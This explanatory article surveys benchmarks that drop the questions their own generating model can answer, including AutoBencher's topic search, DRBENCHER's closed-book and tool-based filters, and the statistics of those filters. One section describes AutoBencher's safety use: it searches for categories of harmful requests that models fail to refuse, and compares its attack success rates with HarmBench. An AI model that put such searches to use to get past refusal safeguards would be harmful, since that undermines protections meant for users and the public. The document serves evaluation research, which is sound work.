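# Benchmarks that discard the questions their own generating model can solve

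## What is a benchmark that filters out what its own generator can solve?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question has a gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. People wrote most of the well-known benchmarks, but in recent years researchers have also had language models write them. Some of these researchers then have the same model try to answer its own questions, discard the ones it gets right, and publish the rest as the benchmark.

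The generator is the model that writes the questions. The filter model is the one whose success or failure at answering a question decides whether it stays. When one model does both jobs, the filter is a self-filter, which *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) calls a "self-referential filter". A test-taker is any model that answers the questions, either to guide the benchmark's construction or to be scored. Models can answer closed-book, from what they learned in training, or tool-augmented, using a browser, databases or a Python interpreter.

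### Why anyone would filter this way

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and approach the highest level that any model has reached. They divide the gap between the top and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), a saturation index between 0 and 1. Their standard error treats a test of n questions as if it had √n, so that very large tests do not dominate. With 10,000 questions and scores of 90% and 88%, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and the index is about 0.8. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

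A saturated benchmark has little headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable one, and harder questions restore it. But the index depends only on how far apart the scores are, so a test on which the top models score between 3% and 4% gets the same value as one on which they score between 96% and 97%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation. A harder test helps compare models only if some of them can still answer some of its questions.

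Experts are the obvious people to write harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among expert-curated benchmarks than among others of similar age, although the groups differ enough in age to make the comparison uncertain. But experts are slow and expensive. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how 61 specialists produced GPQA, a science test whose main set has 448 questions. Two other experts worked through each question, and then three non-experts tried it with full web access, spending nearly 40 minutes on average. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that research mathematicians took months to produce a few hundred problems for FrontierMath. Also, as models improve, fewer people can write questions that the models will fail.

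Language models can write many questions at low cost, but the questions tend to be easy. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) prompted GPT-4o for challenging questions about documents, and for mathematics they used an existing recipe that rewrites school problems into more complex ones. Three leading models of the time answered 73% to 81% of the document questions and 82.5% to 88.9% of the mathematics problems. On inspection, 34 of the 100 mathematics problems were ambiguous or wrong in some way. Their explanation for the easiness is that if a model writes a problem and then works out the answer itself, the problem is one it can solve.

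Models are also poor judges of difficulty. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), the target difficulty of a model's questions barely correlated with their actual difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.021 on a language-understanding task. When the model rated its finished questions instead, the correlation rose only to 0.089. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), models scored higher on model-written versions of two reading datasets than on the human-written originals, with one exception.

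This gap persists in newer models. In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a mathematics question that exactly one of two given models could solve, after four rounds of trial questions to find out what the two could do. The best model succeeded in 44.9% of attempts. A self-filter tests whether the generator can answer each question, so the generator doesn't have to judge how hard the question is.

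### The loop in five steps

Projects differ in the details, but the basic procedure runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a question, often with a document or a table in its prompt.
2. The builders fix the gold answer, for instance by taking it from the document or by running a program.
3. The generator tries to answer the question in a fresh session, usually several times.
4. The builders discard the question if the generator gives the gold answer often enough.
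5. They publish the questions that are left.

Suppose the generator works from the 1931 yearbook of a harbour town called Port Ellery (the town, the book and both questions are invented). It first writes the question "Who was the British king in 1931?", with the gold answer George V. In a fresh session without the yearbook, the generator answers "George V" five times out of five, so the benchmark discards the question. The generator then writes "How many more ships entered the harbour of Port Ellery in 1931 than in 1930?" The yearbook lists 412 ships for 1931 and 388 for 1930, so the gold answer is 24. Without the yearbook, the generator guesses 15, then 40, then says it does not know, so the benchmark keeps the question.

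The generator could write the second question because it had the right page at the time, but it doesn't have that page when it answers. With a browser it might find the yearbook online, and the question would then be discarded too. For this reason, Lee and colleagues run the third step twice, first closed-book and then with tools. The fourth step can keep faulty questions. If someone had copied the figures wrongly and recorded 42 as the gold answer, the generator would also have failed and the question would have stayed, because the filter only checks whether the attempts match the gold answer.

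### Three choices to keep apart

Descriptions of filtered benchmarks often run together who does the filtering, what unit the builders select and what the filter is for.

The filter model may be the generator or another model, and a single project can use both approaches. In CHASE, a framework that Patel and colleagues built as an alternative to direct prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote mathematics problems by chaining school exercises together, each building on the result of the one before. The team then dropped roughly 75% of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which made this an early but partial self-filter. For the CHASE document questions, GPT-4o was the generator and GPT-4o-mini the filter model. GPT-4o-mini tried each question twice, and the team randomly discarded half of those it got right both times. These two models belong to the same family, and models from one developer or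 lineage tend to share training data and errors. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, describes a filter that uses models from two developers, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and drops a multiple-choice question only if both answer it correctly. The choice of filter model matters because questions that the generator failed in a self-filter may still be easy for another model.

Builders can also select single questions, as DRBENCHER does, or whole topics. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), a generator proposes topics, other models answer a small set of questions on each, and the method searches for topics on which those models do badly. AutoBencher never discards a single question because the generator can solve it, so a hard topic can keep easy questions and hard questions can be lost when an easy topic is dropped. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite AutoBencher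 for their question-level filter, which makes the two methods easy to confuse. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, was also built by testing the difficulty of whole tasks. Wolfe recounts that its builders replaced tasks or made them harder until two reference models both scored below 70% on each.

Finally, a filter can serve to make a test hard, or to ensure that its questions require their documents or tools. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of reasoning over a collection of documents, was filtered for both aims. Its builders found that frontier models had memorised a surprising number of old financial statistics, so they first removed every question the models could answer from memory, which left 246. They then gave two strong agents access to the documents, labelled the questions that both got right as easy, and kept the other 133 for the harder version of the test. The first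 filter matters because a question about a document measures memory if a model can answer it without the document. Questions that pass this filter are not necessarily hard, since some of the 246 were easy for an agent that could look things up. They may also stop requiring the documents, as newer models could already answer some of them from memory by the time of publication. A closed-book self-filter can serve either aim, and Lee and colleagues present theirs as a filter for difficulty.

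### Where the method comes from

Researchers were removing what models found easy well before models could write good questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. When people write the wrong answers to such questions, their stylistic habits give away the right one, so a small language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each caption. Classifiers that looked only at style then tried to identify the real ending, and a procedure called adversarial filtering repeatedly replaced the easily spotted generated endings with harder ones. People scored 88% on the resulting test and existing models scored under 60%, but the language model BERT soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% on SWAG when shown only the endings, so much of its success came from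 style. The researchers rebuilt the test with a better text generator and used BERT as the filter model, after which BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) removed whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. Its algorithm, AFLite, trained 64 simple classifiers on a language model's numerical representations of the questions, dropped questions for which at least 75% of the predictions were right, and repeated this until few such questions were left. This cut about 47,000 crowd-written questions to 12,282. The best model then scored 79.1%, against 94% for people, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports a system that scored 91.2%, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning".

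In a second line of work, people wrote questions while testing them against a live model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked crowdworkers to write statements that the model would misjudge as following from a passage, contradicting it or neither. Other people then checked that the writer was right and the model wrong. These confirmed errors fell from 18% of attempts in the first round to 8% in the second, which used a stronger model. On the first round's test set, the model used to collect the questions scored zero by design, while a different model trained on the same two datasets scored 47.6%, where guessing gives 33%. The zero therefore reflected how the team had collected the questions as well as how hard they were. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, later saw signs that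 both filtered datasets and those written against a live model penalize the model used to build them more than other models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public platform with repeated rounds for four tasks, partly because GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, had saturated within a year.

As models improved, the writers had to know more and the screening models had to be stronger. For Humanity's Last Exam (2025), experts wrote the questions and the organisers screened them against frontier models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sets out a similar rule for mathematical questions, under which contributors test each question on five current models and the platform accepts it only if at most three answer correctly. The guidelines also exclude questions that models fail merely because they misread a symbol or have not yet learned the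 source material, since a count of wrong answers cannot identify these cases. People write the questions in both projects, whereas in a self-filtered benchmark the model that screens the questions also writes them.

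## How does AutoBencher find questions that models get wrong?

AutoBencher treats building a benchmark as a search. Li and colleagues at Stanford University express what they want from a test as formulas. A language model then proposes topics in rounds, and the results of each round guide the next proposals. The team used the method to test knowledge and skill in history, economics, science, mathematics and several languages, and to find kinds of harmful request that models fail to refuse. They posted the first version of the paper in July 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2025.

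### What the search maximises

AutoBencher searches over short descriptions of datasets, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". The generator turns each description c into a dataset D(c) of questions with gold answers. A group of existing models answers the questions, and the accuracy vector v(c) lists each model's accuracy. Li and colleagues want a dataset to have four properties, three of which they compute from v(c).

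The first is difficulty, the error rate of the best model:

difficulty(c) = 1 − max v(c)

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, so if the best model answers 56% of the questions correctly, the difficulty is 0.44. The other models' scores don't affect it, because a test leaves room for improvement only to the extent that the best model gets questions wrong. If sixteen models score zero on a topic and one scores 95%, the topic's difficulty is 0.05.

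Separability is the mean absolute deviation of the accuracies, or how far the models lie from their common average:

separability(c) = mean of |v(c) − mean v(c)|

Swapping a few questions can reverse the order of two models with almost the same accuracy, so a ranking is more reliable when the scores are spread out. The separability term also keeps the search away from impossible tests. If every model scores zero, as in the low-scoring stagnation that Akhtar and colleagues describe, difficulty reaches its maximum of 1 but separability is 0.

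Novelty measures how badly older benchmarks predict the new results. A linear regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new dataset from its accuracies on the older ones, and the predicted order of the models is then compared with the real one:

novelty(c) = 1 − rank correlation between predicted accuracies and v(c)

Li and colleagues use MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to explain why this term is needed. MMLU was still fairly difficult at the time, with a best accuracy of 86%, and it separated the models well. But its ranking of them had a 94% correlation with the ranking on ARC, an older set of science questions, so researchers learned little from it. The regression can also give an older benchmark a negative weight, so a topic that exactly reverses the ranking on a single older benchmark is still predictable and has zero novelty.

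The fourth property, salience, is a yes-or-no condition. The user specifies a set S of topics that matter, and c must belong to it. For knowledge and multilingual questions, Li and colleagues counted a topic as salient if its Wikipedia article had more than 500,000 page views. For mathematics, they judged the topics by hand. Without this condition, the search could find difficult questions by moving to unimportant subjects.

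The complete objective is a weighted sum:

maximise J(c) = novelty(c) + β₁ × difficulty(c) + β₂ × separability(c), where c belongs to S

Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 so that the three terms have similar scales. With these weights, one extra percentage point of separability counts as much as ten points of difficulty. AutoBencher can therefore choose an easier topic over a harder one if the easier topic ranks the models more clearly or in a more surprising way.

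### The algorithm, line by line

Li and colleagues identify three problems with the simplest way to maximise J, which is to have the generator propose many topics, write questions on each, and keep the topic with the highest score. The generator can get its own gold answers wrong, its abilities limit how hard its questions can be, and it tends to propose well-known topics that other models also know well. AutoBencher addresses the first two problems with privileged information, which the generator has while writing a question and the test-taker lacks while answering it. It addresses the third with adaptive search, in which the generator sees how earlier topics turned out.

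The published algorithm has thirteen lines, which make up these steps:

1. Line 1 creates an empty record of the topics tried so far, and line 2 starts a loop of eight rounds.
2. In line 3 the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the record and proposes five topics. Its prompt asks for topics on which models will have low accuracy.
3. Line 4 removes the topics that are not salient.
4. In lines 5 and 6 the generator writes 50 questions on each remaining topic. For knowledge questions it works from Wikipedia articles. For multilingual ones it writes in English first, and a translation system converts the question and answer. For mathematics it writes a Python program along with each question, and the program's output becomes the gold answer.
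5. In line 7 test-takers answer the questions without the articles, the translation system or Python. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Mistral-7B, which are all weaker than the generator.
6. Line 8 adds each topic to the record with its accuracy, and the next round begins.
7. After the last round, lines 9 and 10 collect every topic in the record and compute J for each, using the accuracies of 17 models.
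8. Lines 11 to 13 pick the topic with the highest J, have the generator write a larger dataset on it, and return that dataset as the benchmark.

The rounds use only accuracy because novelty and separability depend on the whole group of models. A topic on which Mistral-7B scores poorly may therefore reach the final ranking but rank low there because a stronger model scores well on it.

The larger dataset in line 12 also reduces the role of luck. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and eight rounds of five topics produce up to 40 such measurements. The highest-scoring topic will often be one whose questions scored well on the objective by chance. New questions on the same topic give a fairer measurement if researchers exclude the original 50 when they score the models.

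### A round with numbers

Li and colleagues illustrate the record with three first-round topics: important events in the Second World War (accuracy 0.90), key figures in the Industrial Revolution (0.93), and the history of science (0.70). The rest of this example is invented.

The history of science caused the most errors, so in the second round the generator proposes five topics in that area: the microscope, the chemical revolution, the Royal Society, early calendars and a little-known maker of barometers. The barometer maker's Wikipedia article has 40,000 page views, so line 4 removes that topic. The generator writes 50 questions on each of the other four. A test-taker, model D, has an accuracy of 0.82 on the microscope, 0.76 on the chemical revolution, 0.56 on the Royal Society and 0.30 on early calendars, and the four topics go into the record with these accuracies. In the third round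 the generator will probably propose more topics like early calendars.

Suppose the search stops here and the final ranking uses four models instead of 17. On the only older benchmark, model A scored 90%, B 80%, C 70% and D 60%. The two hardest topics compare as follows.

| | Early calendars | Royal Society |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A, B, C, D | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.62, 0.42, 0.52, 0.56 |
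| Difficulty | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Separability | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Novelty | 0 | 0.80 |
| J | 0 + 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40 | 0.80 + 0.38 + 0.60 = 1.78 |

On early calendars, the models finish in the order that the older benchmark predicts, so the rank correlation is 1 and the novelty is 0. On the Royal Society, D rises from last place to second and B falls from second to last, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.2. AutoBencher selects the Royal Society, although early calendars were harder for both the test-taker and the best model. It then has the generator write a larger set of questions about the Royal Society and publishes all of them, including those that every model can answer.

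### Why this is not a self-filter

AutoBencher selects whole topics and doesn't discard individual questions that its generating model can solve. During the rounds, it uses the failures of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Mistral-7B to identify promising topics. The 17 models in the final ranking include members of the GPT-4 family, which are closely related to the generator, but they affect only the scores of whole topics.

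In mathematics, one of the topics AutoBencher selected was the probability of two dependent events. One of its questions asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then a number divisible by 2 from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The answer is 1, because every possible draw meets the condition. A filter that tested each question on a capable model would very likely have removed this question.

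Lee and colleagues cite AutoBencher when they introduce DRBENCHER's self-filter, but their related work section describes it more accurately, as a method that optimises for salience, difficulty and novelty. They may have cited it with the self-filter only to credit the general idea of making a generated test difficult.

Lee and colleagues also mark AutoBencher as lacking gold answers computed by a program. This is true of its history, economics and science questions, for which the generator takes the answer from an article, but the answers to its mathematics questions come from running Python code. DRBENCHER, by contrast, computes every gold answer this way.

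*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) applies AutoBencher's formulas to a different kind of selection. It starts from an existing benchmark and replaces the questions one at a time. A generator writes several new versions of a question, and a second model checks that each version has a correct answer and still tests the same skill. A random sample of models then attempts the valid versions. The versions with the highest average loss, a measure of how badly the models did, serve as examples for the generator's next attempt. The sample size is the square root of the number of available models, rounded up, so a pool of 17 would supply five.

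In ArenaBencher, Liu and colleagues cite AutoBencher for their definitions of difficulty and separability, but they use these to assess the finished benchmark. ArenaBencher selects individual questions, as a self-filter does, but it relies on failures from several models, as AutoBencher does.

### Results against human-written tests

Li and colleagues compared their datasets with human-written tests. For history, economics and science, they used 15 MMLU subjects. For mathematics, they used seven datasets of basic skills such as algebra and probability, and for languages, XOR QA, a set of questions in seven languages. Each cell below gives the value for the human-written test, then the value for AutoBencher.

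| Domain | Novelty | Separability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.103 → 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.056 → 0.321 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.400 → 0.475 |
| Multilingual | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.606 → 0.113 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.386 → 0.514 |

On history questions, the best model's error rate rose from about 10% on MMLU to 44% on AutoBencher. Error rates on science questions changed much less, because MMLU's science subjects were already hard for the models of early 2024.

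Li and colleagues report that, on average, difficulty rose by 22%, rank correlation with older tests fell by 27%, and separability (the accuracy gaps between models) grew by 1%. They say these improvements hold across all domains, but two results in their table contradict this. In mathematics, separability fell from 0.178 to 0.122. In the multilingual row, difficulty fell from 0.606 to 0.113, which would mean that the best model answered 39% of the human-written questions correctly and 89% of AutoBencher's.

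The multilingual figures are hard to reconcile with a method that searches for difficult questions. With AutoBencher's own weights, the printed values give a J of about 1.28 for the human-written test, XOR QA, and 1.15 for AutoBencher's, so the search would have produced a test that scored worse than the human-written one. The two difficulty values may be swapped in the table. If so, AutoBencher's multilingual set was much harder than XOR QA, but the row as printed is evidence against that.

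The reported average increases of 22% in difficulty, 27% in novelty and 1% in separability do not depend on this row, since history, economics and science alone give nearly the same averages (0.226, 0.27 and 0.012). The claim that the test is harder is therefore well supported for the three subjects compared with MMLU, has some support in mathematics and is unresolved for other languages.

Even for those three subjects, the comparison favours AutoBencher. It searched up to 40 topics for high scores on the same metrics reported in the results, while MMLU's writers were not trying to maximise them. MMLU also offers four possible answers to each question, so a model can expect to get a quarter right by guessing. The AutoBencher examples that Li and colleagues print have no answer options, which may account for some of the added difficulty.

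To find out how much the feedback between rounds contributed, Li and colleagues removed it. They just asked the generator for salient, difficult and diverse topics, and kept the final ranking step the same. Difficulty was 0.257 in history, 0.206 in economics and 0.144 in science. In history and economics, roughly half of the gain over MMLU therefore came from the feedback, and the rest from the final ranking and the way the questions were written. In science, the gain depended entirely on the feedback, since the questions written without it were much easier than MMLU's, at 0.144 against 0.400. Li and colleagues write that the version without feedback still beats the human-written tests on every measure, but this is wrong for science.

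The effect on novelty is less certain. In history, novelty was 0.24 ± 0.07 without the feedback and 0.39 ± 0.10 with it. These ranges overlap, as do those for the other two subjects. The table gives no margins for difficulty, so it's unclear how much difficulty would vary between runs.

Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the gold answers and found that 5% were wrong. The rate was 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. Li and colleagues cite a range of 1% to 5% for human-made datasets, so history and science were somewhat above that range. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong, so up to 7 of the 47.5 percentage points of difficulty in science could come from faulty questions. The crowdworkers also rated the questions about as important as MMLU's on average, although they rated a few as not important at all.

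One run cost about $15 and used roughly 750,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. About three quarters went to writing questions, while proposing topics took 43,000 and testing the test-takers took 147,000. The breakdown doesn't separately list running all 17 models in the final ranking, so the full cost of selecting a topic may be higher, though still far less than the cost of hiring experts. Li and colleagues produced around 4,000 questions in total.

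### Fordism and the Permian extinction

Some topics that AutoBencher selected changed the ranking of the models substantially. One was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro, then one of Google's stronger models, had an average rank of 6 on the MMLU economics subjects but ranked 16th of the 17 models on Fordism. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from 8th to 2nd and nearly matched Claude 3 Sonnet. On the Permian extinction, the most severe extinction known, Gemini Pro fell seven places and Claude 2.0 fell four. On both topics, Gemini Pro did worse than some models with only 7 billion parameters, such as Mistral-7B. On secret societies, Gemini Pro fell from 6th to 16th, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 7th to 3rd.

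Li and colleagues describe such results as knowledge gaps that existing benchmarks had missed. A developer could use them as such, because they identify a subject to check. But the novelty term selects for large changes in rank, and with 40 topics and 17 models, there are many opportunities for one to occur by chance. Ranks can also make small differences look large. On AutoBencher's economics questions, the models' accuracies were only 2.6 percentage points from their average, so a fall of ten places may correspond to a modest loss of accuracy.

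Some questions are also narrower than their topics. One question about the Permian extinction is what happened to the ammonoids, a group of shelled sea animals. The gold answer is that they suffered a selective extinction pulse ten million years before the main event. A model could know that the main extinction nearly wiped them out and still be marked wrong for leaving out this earlier pulse, which the generator found in the article. A model may therefore know more about the extinction than a low score on this topic suggests.

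### The safety setting

For the safety tests, Li and colleagues kept the search and changed the objective. A description c now names a category of harmful request, and the correct response to every request in it is to refuse. A model's accuracy is therefore the share of requests that it refuses, and the search maximises the attack success rate:

attack success rate(c) = 1 − average refusal rate over all models

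This formula averages over the models, whereas difficulty depends only on the best model. A category can therefore score well even if one cautious model refuses everything in it. Instead of meeting the salience condition, a category must be harmful according to a list drawn from earlier safety datasets. The generator needs no privileged information, because the right answer is known before it writes anything. It proposed ten categories in each of ten rounds, with ten requests per category, and human annotators later labelled 98.4% of the requests as harmful.

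Models failed to refuse 38% of AutoBencher's requests, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two human-compiled safety tests. The 20% improvement that Li and colleagues report is the average of these 10-point and 30-point leads. The lead over HarmBench is more informative because XSTest mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Direct attacks were still more effective, with a 45% success rate on HarmBench when researchers added text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the models' safeguards. AutoBencher looks for whole categories in which models fail to refuse, rather than tuning individual requests.

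These figures describe models from 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now lists the test as saturated, based on 81 models' responses to directly worded requests. A 10-point lead over HarmBench in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would respond to AutoBencher's categories.

The 38% rate also applies only to a selected set of requests, because the search examined up to 100 categories and favoured those in which refusals failed most often. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in 95 categories and with 40% in the remaining five. Its average across all 100 is 3.9%, but a search that works well will find the five and produce a rate near 40%. Neither number measures how often the model causes harm in ordinary use, which also depends on how many people make such requests.

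Research on social bias shows the same gap. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) searched for everyday questions that models answer differently depending on the user's sex, race or religion. A generator rewrites questions, a target model answers each version three times, and a judge model scores the answers for bias. Subject areas with high scores receive more questions in the next round, and people check the high-scoring questions before they enter the benchmark. Every model they tested gave biased answers in some of the resulting scenarios, but they also cite earlier work that found limited bias in average user interactions and more significant bias in specific domains.

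## How does a filter test the generator with and without tools?

DRBENCHER filters individual questions, whereas AutoBencher selects whole topics. Lee and colleagues at IBM designed it to test deep research agents, which are models that search the web, read what they find and run calculations before answering. Each question describes something without naming it and asks for a number that depends on its properties, so an agent has to identify it, look up one or more figures and do the calculation. The questions cover biochemistry, finance, geophysics, history and computer security.

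### From a database entry to a question

DRBENCHER computes the gold answer before the generator writes the question. Lee and colleagues use Mount Fuji as their running example, with a question about air pressure. (The clues and physical constants below are illustrative.)

The program first queries Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links an entry to another entry or to a value. It looks for mountains with numerical properties such as elevation and accepts only those with links to at least 20 pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, which rules out very obscure ones. For each mountain, it also collects up to 20 chains of two linked facts. One chain might run from Mount Fuji to Shizuoka Prefecture and then to the prefecture's capital.

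Next the program picks a template, which is a formula with matching code. The template for air pressure is:

pressure in kilopascals = P₀ × exp(−Mgh / RT) / 1000

Here P₀ is the pressure at sea level in pascals, M the molar mass of air, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the elevation, R the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvin. Wikidata gives h as 3,776 metres. With standard sea-level pressure and a temperature of 15 °C, the code returns about 64.8, which becomes the gold answer. The generator doesn't do the calculation, so it can't introduce an arithmetic error, but an error in Wikidata would carry over to the gold answer.

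The generator then turns each chain into one descriptive fact, favoring specific facts over general ones. DRBENCHER checks that the fact appears in the chain and that Wikipedia supports it. If fewer than three facts pass, the program moves on to another mountain. In a second call, the generator combines the facts with the calculation. The result might read: "A volcano on the border of Yamanashi and Shizuoka last erupted in 1707 and became a World Heritage site in 2013. What is the air pressure at its summit, in kilopascals, at 15 °C?"

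DRBENCHER then runs three checks. It reruns the code and compares the result with the gold answer, searches the question for the mountain's name or the answer, and rejects questions whose clues could fit something else. Rerunning the code catches a mismatch between the code and the recorded answer, but not a wrong elevation, because both runs use the same figure.

Lee and colleagues also give each question a complexity score, which is the number of things to identify plus the number of properties to look up. The Mount Fuji question scores 2, as does a question about pendulum drift on the Zugspitze, a German mountain whose elevation the agent must find. A question about the population density of Los Ángeles in Chile scores 3, because the agent must look up both population and area. They don't use this score to decide which questions to keep.

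### Ten attempts from memory and ten with tools

The questions that pass these checks go through two filter stages. The same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, generates the questions and makes all the attempts to answer them. Lee and colleagues say they chose it for practical reasons and that any capable model with tool access could do the same work.

| Setting | Closed-book stage | Tool stage |
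|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | 10 | 10 |
| Tools | none | browser, domain tools, Python |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Maximum steps per attempt | not applicable | 200 |
| Time limit for a tool | not applicable | 60 seconds |
| Counts as correct | within 5% of the gold answer | within 5% of the gold answer |
| Discard the question at | 5 or more correct | 5 or more correct |

If the generator identifies Mount Fuji from the clues, recalls its height and gets the pressure right in seven of ten closed-book attempts, DRBENCHER discards the question before the tool stage. If the clues describe a lesser-known mountain and the generator succeeds only once, the question moves on to the tool stage, where the generator can search for the clues, open the mountain's page and run the formula in Python. DRBENCHER keeps the question only if at least six of ten attempts with tools also fail.

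Temperature controls how much a model's output varies between attempts. Lee and colleagues set it higher in the tool stage so that the agent tries different approaches and is more likely to succeed at least once. But their rule removes a question only after five successes. If the extra variety produces one success and several careless failures, the higher temperature makes the question more likely to stay. Their reasoning would fit a stricter rule that removes a question after any success. Under that rule, a question with a true solve rate of 0.1 would remain after ten attempts only 35% of the time.

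### What the threshold lets through

The solve rate is the share of repeated attempts at a question that a model gets right. Ten attempts give only an estimate of it, so chance affects which questions stay. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a question survives one stage with this probability:

P(survive) = sum over k = 0 to 4 of C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The formula adds up the probabilities of getting zero to four correct answers, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten attempts succeed. The table compares the ten-attempt rule with a single attempt, a majority of three, and forty attempts with the same threshold of one half.

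| True solve rate | 1 attempt | Majority of 3 | 10 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 78% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With ten attempts, the filter nearly always keeps questions that the generator rarely solves and nearly always discards those it usually solves. It is much less reliable in between. It discards a question with a solve rate of 0.3 about 15% of the time, and keeps one with a solve rate of 0.5 about 38% of the time. The second rate is below 50% because the filter discards questions solved exactly five times, which is the most likely single result.

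How much these errors matter depends on the mix of easy and hard questions the generator writes. Suppose it produces 800 questions with a solve rate of 0.7 and 200 with a solve rate of 0.1. After one stage of ten attempts, about 38 of the easier questions and almost all the harder ones remain, so the easier questions make up 16% of what is left. With a single attempt the share would be 57%, and with forty attempts about 1%. A generator that writes mostly easy questions therefore needs a more accurate filter than one that often writes hard ones.

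More attempts make the filter more precise, but each additional one helps less. At a solve rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with ten attempts and 8 with forty, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. The threshold sets which solve rates are too high. If two correct answers out of ten were enough to discard a question, one with a solve rate of 0.3 would survive 15% of the time instead of 85%. The generator would then have to write more questions to fill the same test, and a larger share of the test would be questions with wrong gold answers, because the generator almost never "solves" those.

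The tool stage takes most of the time, since ten attempts of up to 200 steps each can add up to 2,000 steps for one question. In *Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026), a test of whether agents can use software that simulates trading strategies, agents with tools needed 83 to 103 minutes for 30 questions, while models without tools took between one and eight. Lee and colleagues report two to six hours for a typical DRBENCHER topic on a machine with eight graphics processors. Builders could save some of this time by stopping after five correct answers or six wrong ones, when the outcome is already settled. A question that the generator always fails would then take six attempts instead of ten.

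The calculation also assumes that attempts fail independently, which is less likely to be true when the generator uses tools. If a database is offline while the generator works on a question, all ten attempts may fail for the same reason, and the filter will keep an easy question. Repeating the attempts on another day would guard against this better than adding more attempts on the same day.

### What each stage removes

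The closed-book stage removes questions that the generator can answer from memory and some that it can guess. A rough guess can be enough for air pressure, which falls slowly with height. An answer within 5% of 64.8 kilopascals corresponds to an elevation between about 3,360 and 4,210 metres, so a model that doesn't recognise Mount Fuji but assumes a 4,000-metre mountain would pass. In the final scoring, Lee and colleagues allow an error of only 2%, or about 170 metres either way, and the same guess would be wrong. The filter therefore discards some questions that the generator would have got wrong under the stricter limit.

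The gap may be wider in history, where the final scoring requires an exact match. The listed filter settings make no exception for history, so the filter may have applied its 5% tolerance to dates. If it did, it would have accepted guesses up to 95 years off when the correct answer was 1900.

The tool stage removes questions that the generator can answer by looking things up and calculating. It probably also removes most of the questions that the closed-book stage would, since a generator that can answer from memory can still do so when it has tools. Running the closed-book stage first saves money by removing the easiest questions before the more expensive tool stage. Requiring questions to pass both stages also makes the filter stricter. A question with a solve rate of 0.5 under both conditions has a 38% chance of passing each stage, but only about a 14% chance of passing both.

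The remaining questions may have clues that are hard to trace, figures that are hard to find, or calculations that the generator gets wrong. They may also have a wrong gold answer, which the generator would not reproduce by searching more. Human reviewers accepted roughly three quarters of the questions the pipeline produced, and the strongest model answered about 20% of the accepted questions correctly.

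A diversity filter then removes near-duplicates. A small language model converts each question into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings. DRBENCHER treats two questions as near-duplicates if one minus the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.3. It removes the question with the most near-duplicates, updates the remaining pairs and repeats until no near-duplicates remain. If question A resembles both B and C, but B and C don't resemble each other, the filter removes only A. This left 354 questions. Because this step comes last, the generator may have used up to 20 attempts on a question that is then dropped as a duplicate. Filtering for diversity earlier would take less computation, but it might remove the only question of a similar pair that was hard enough to be kept.

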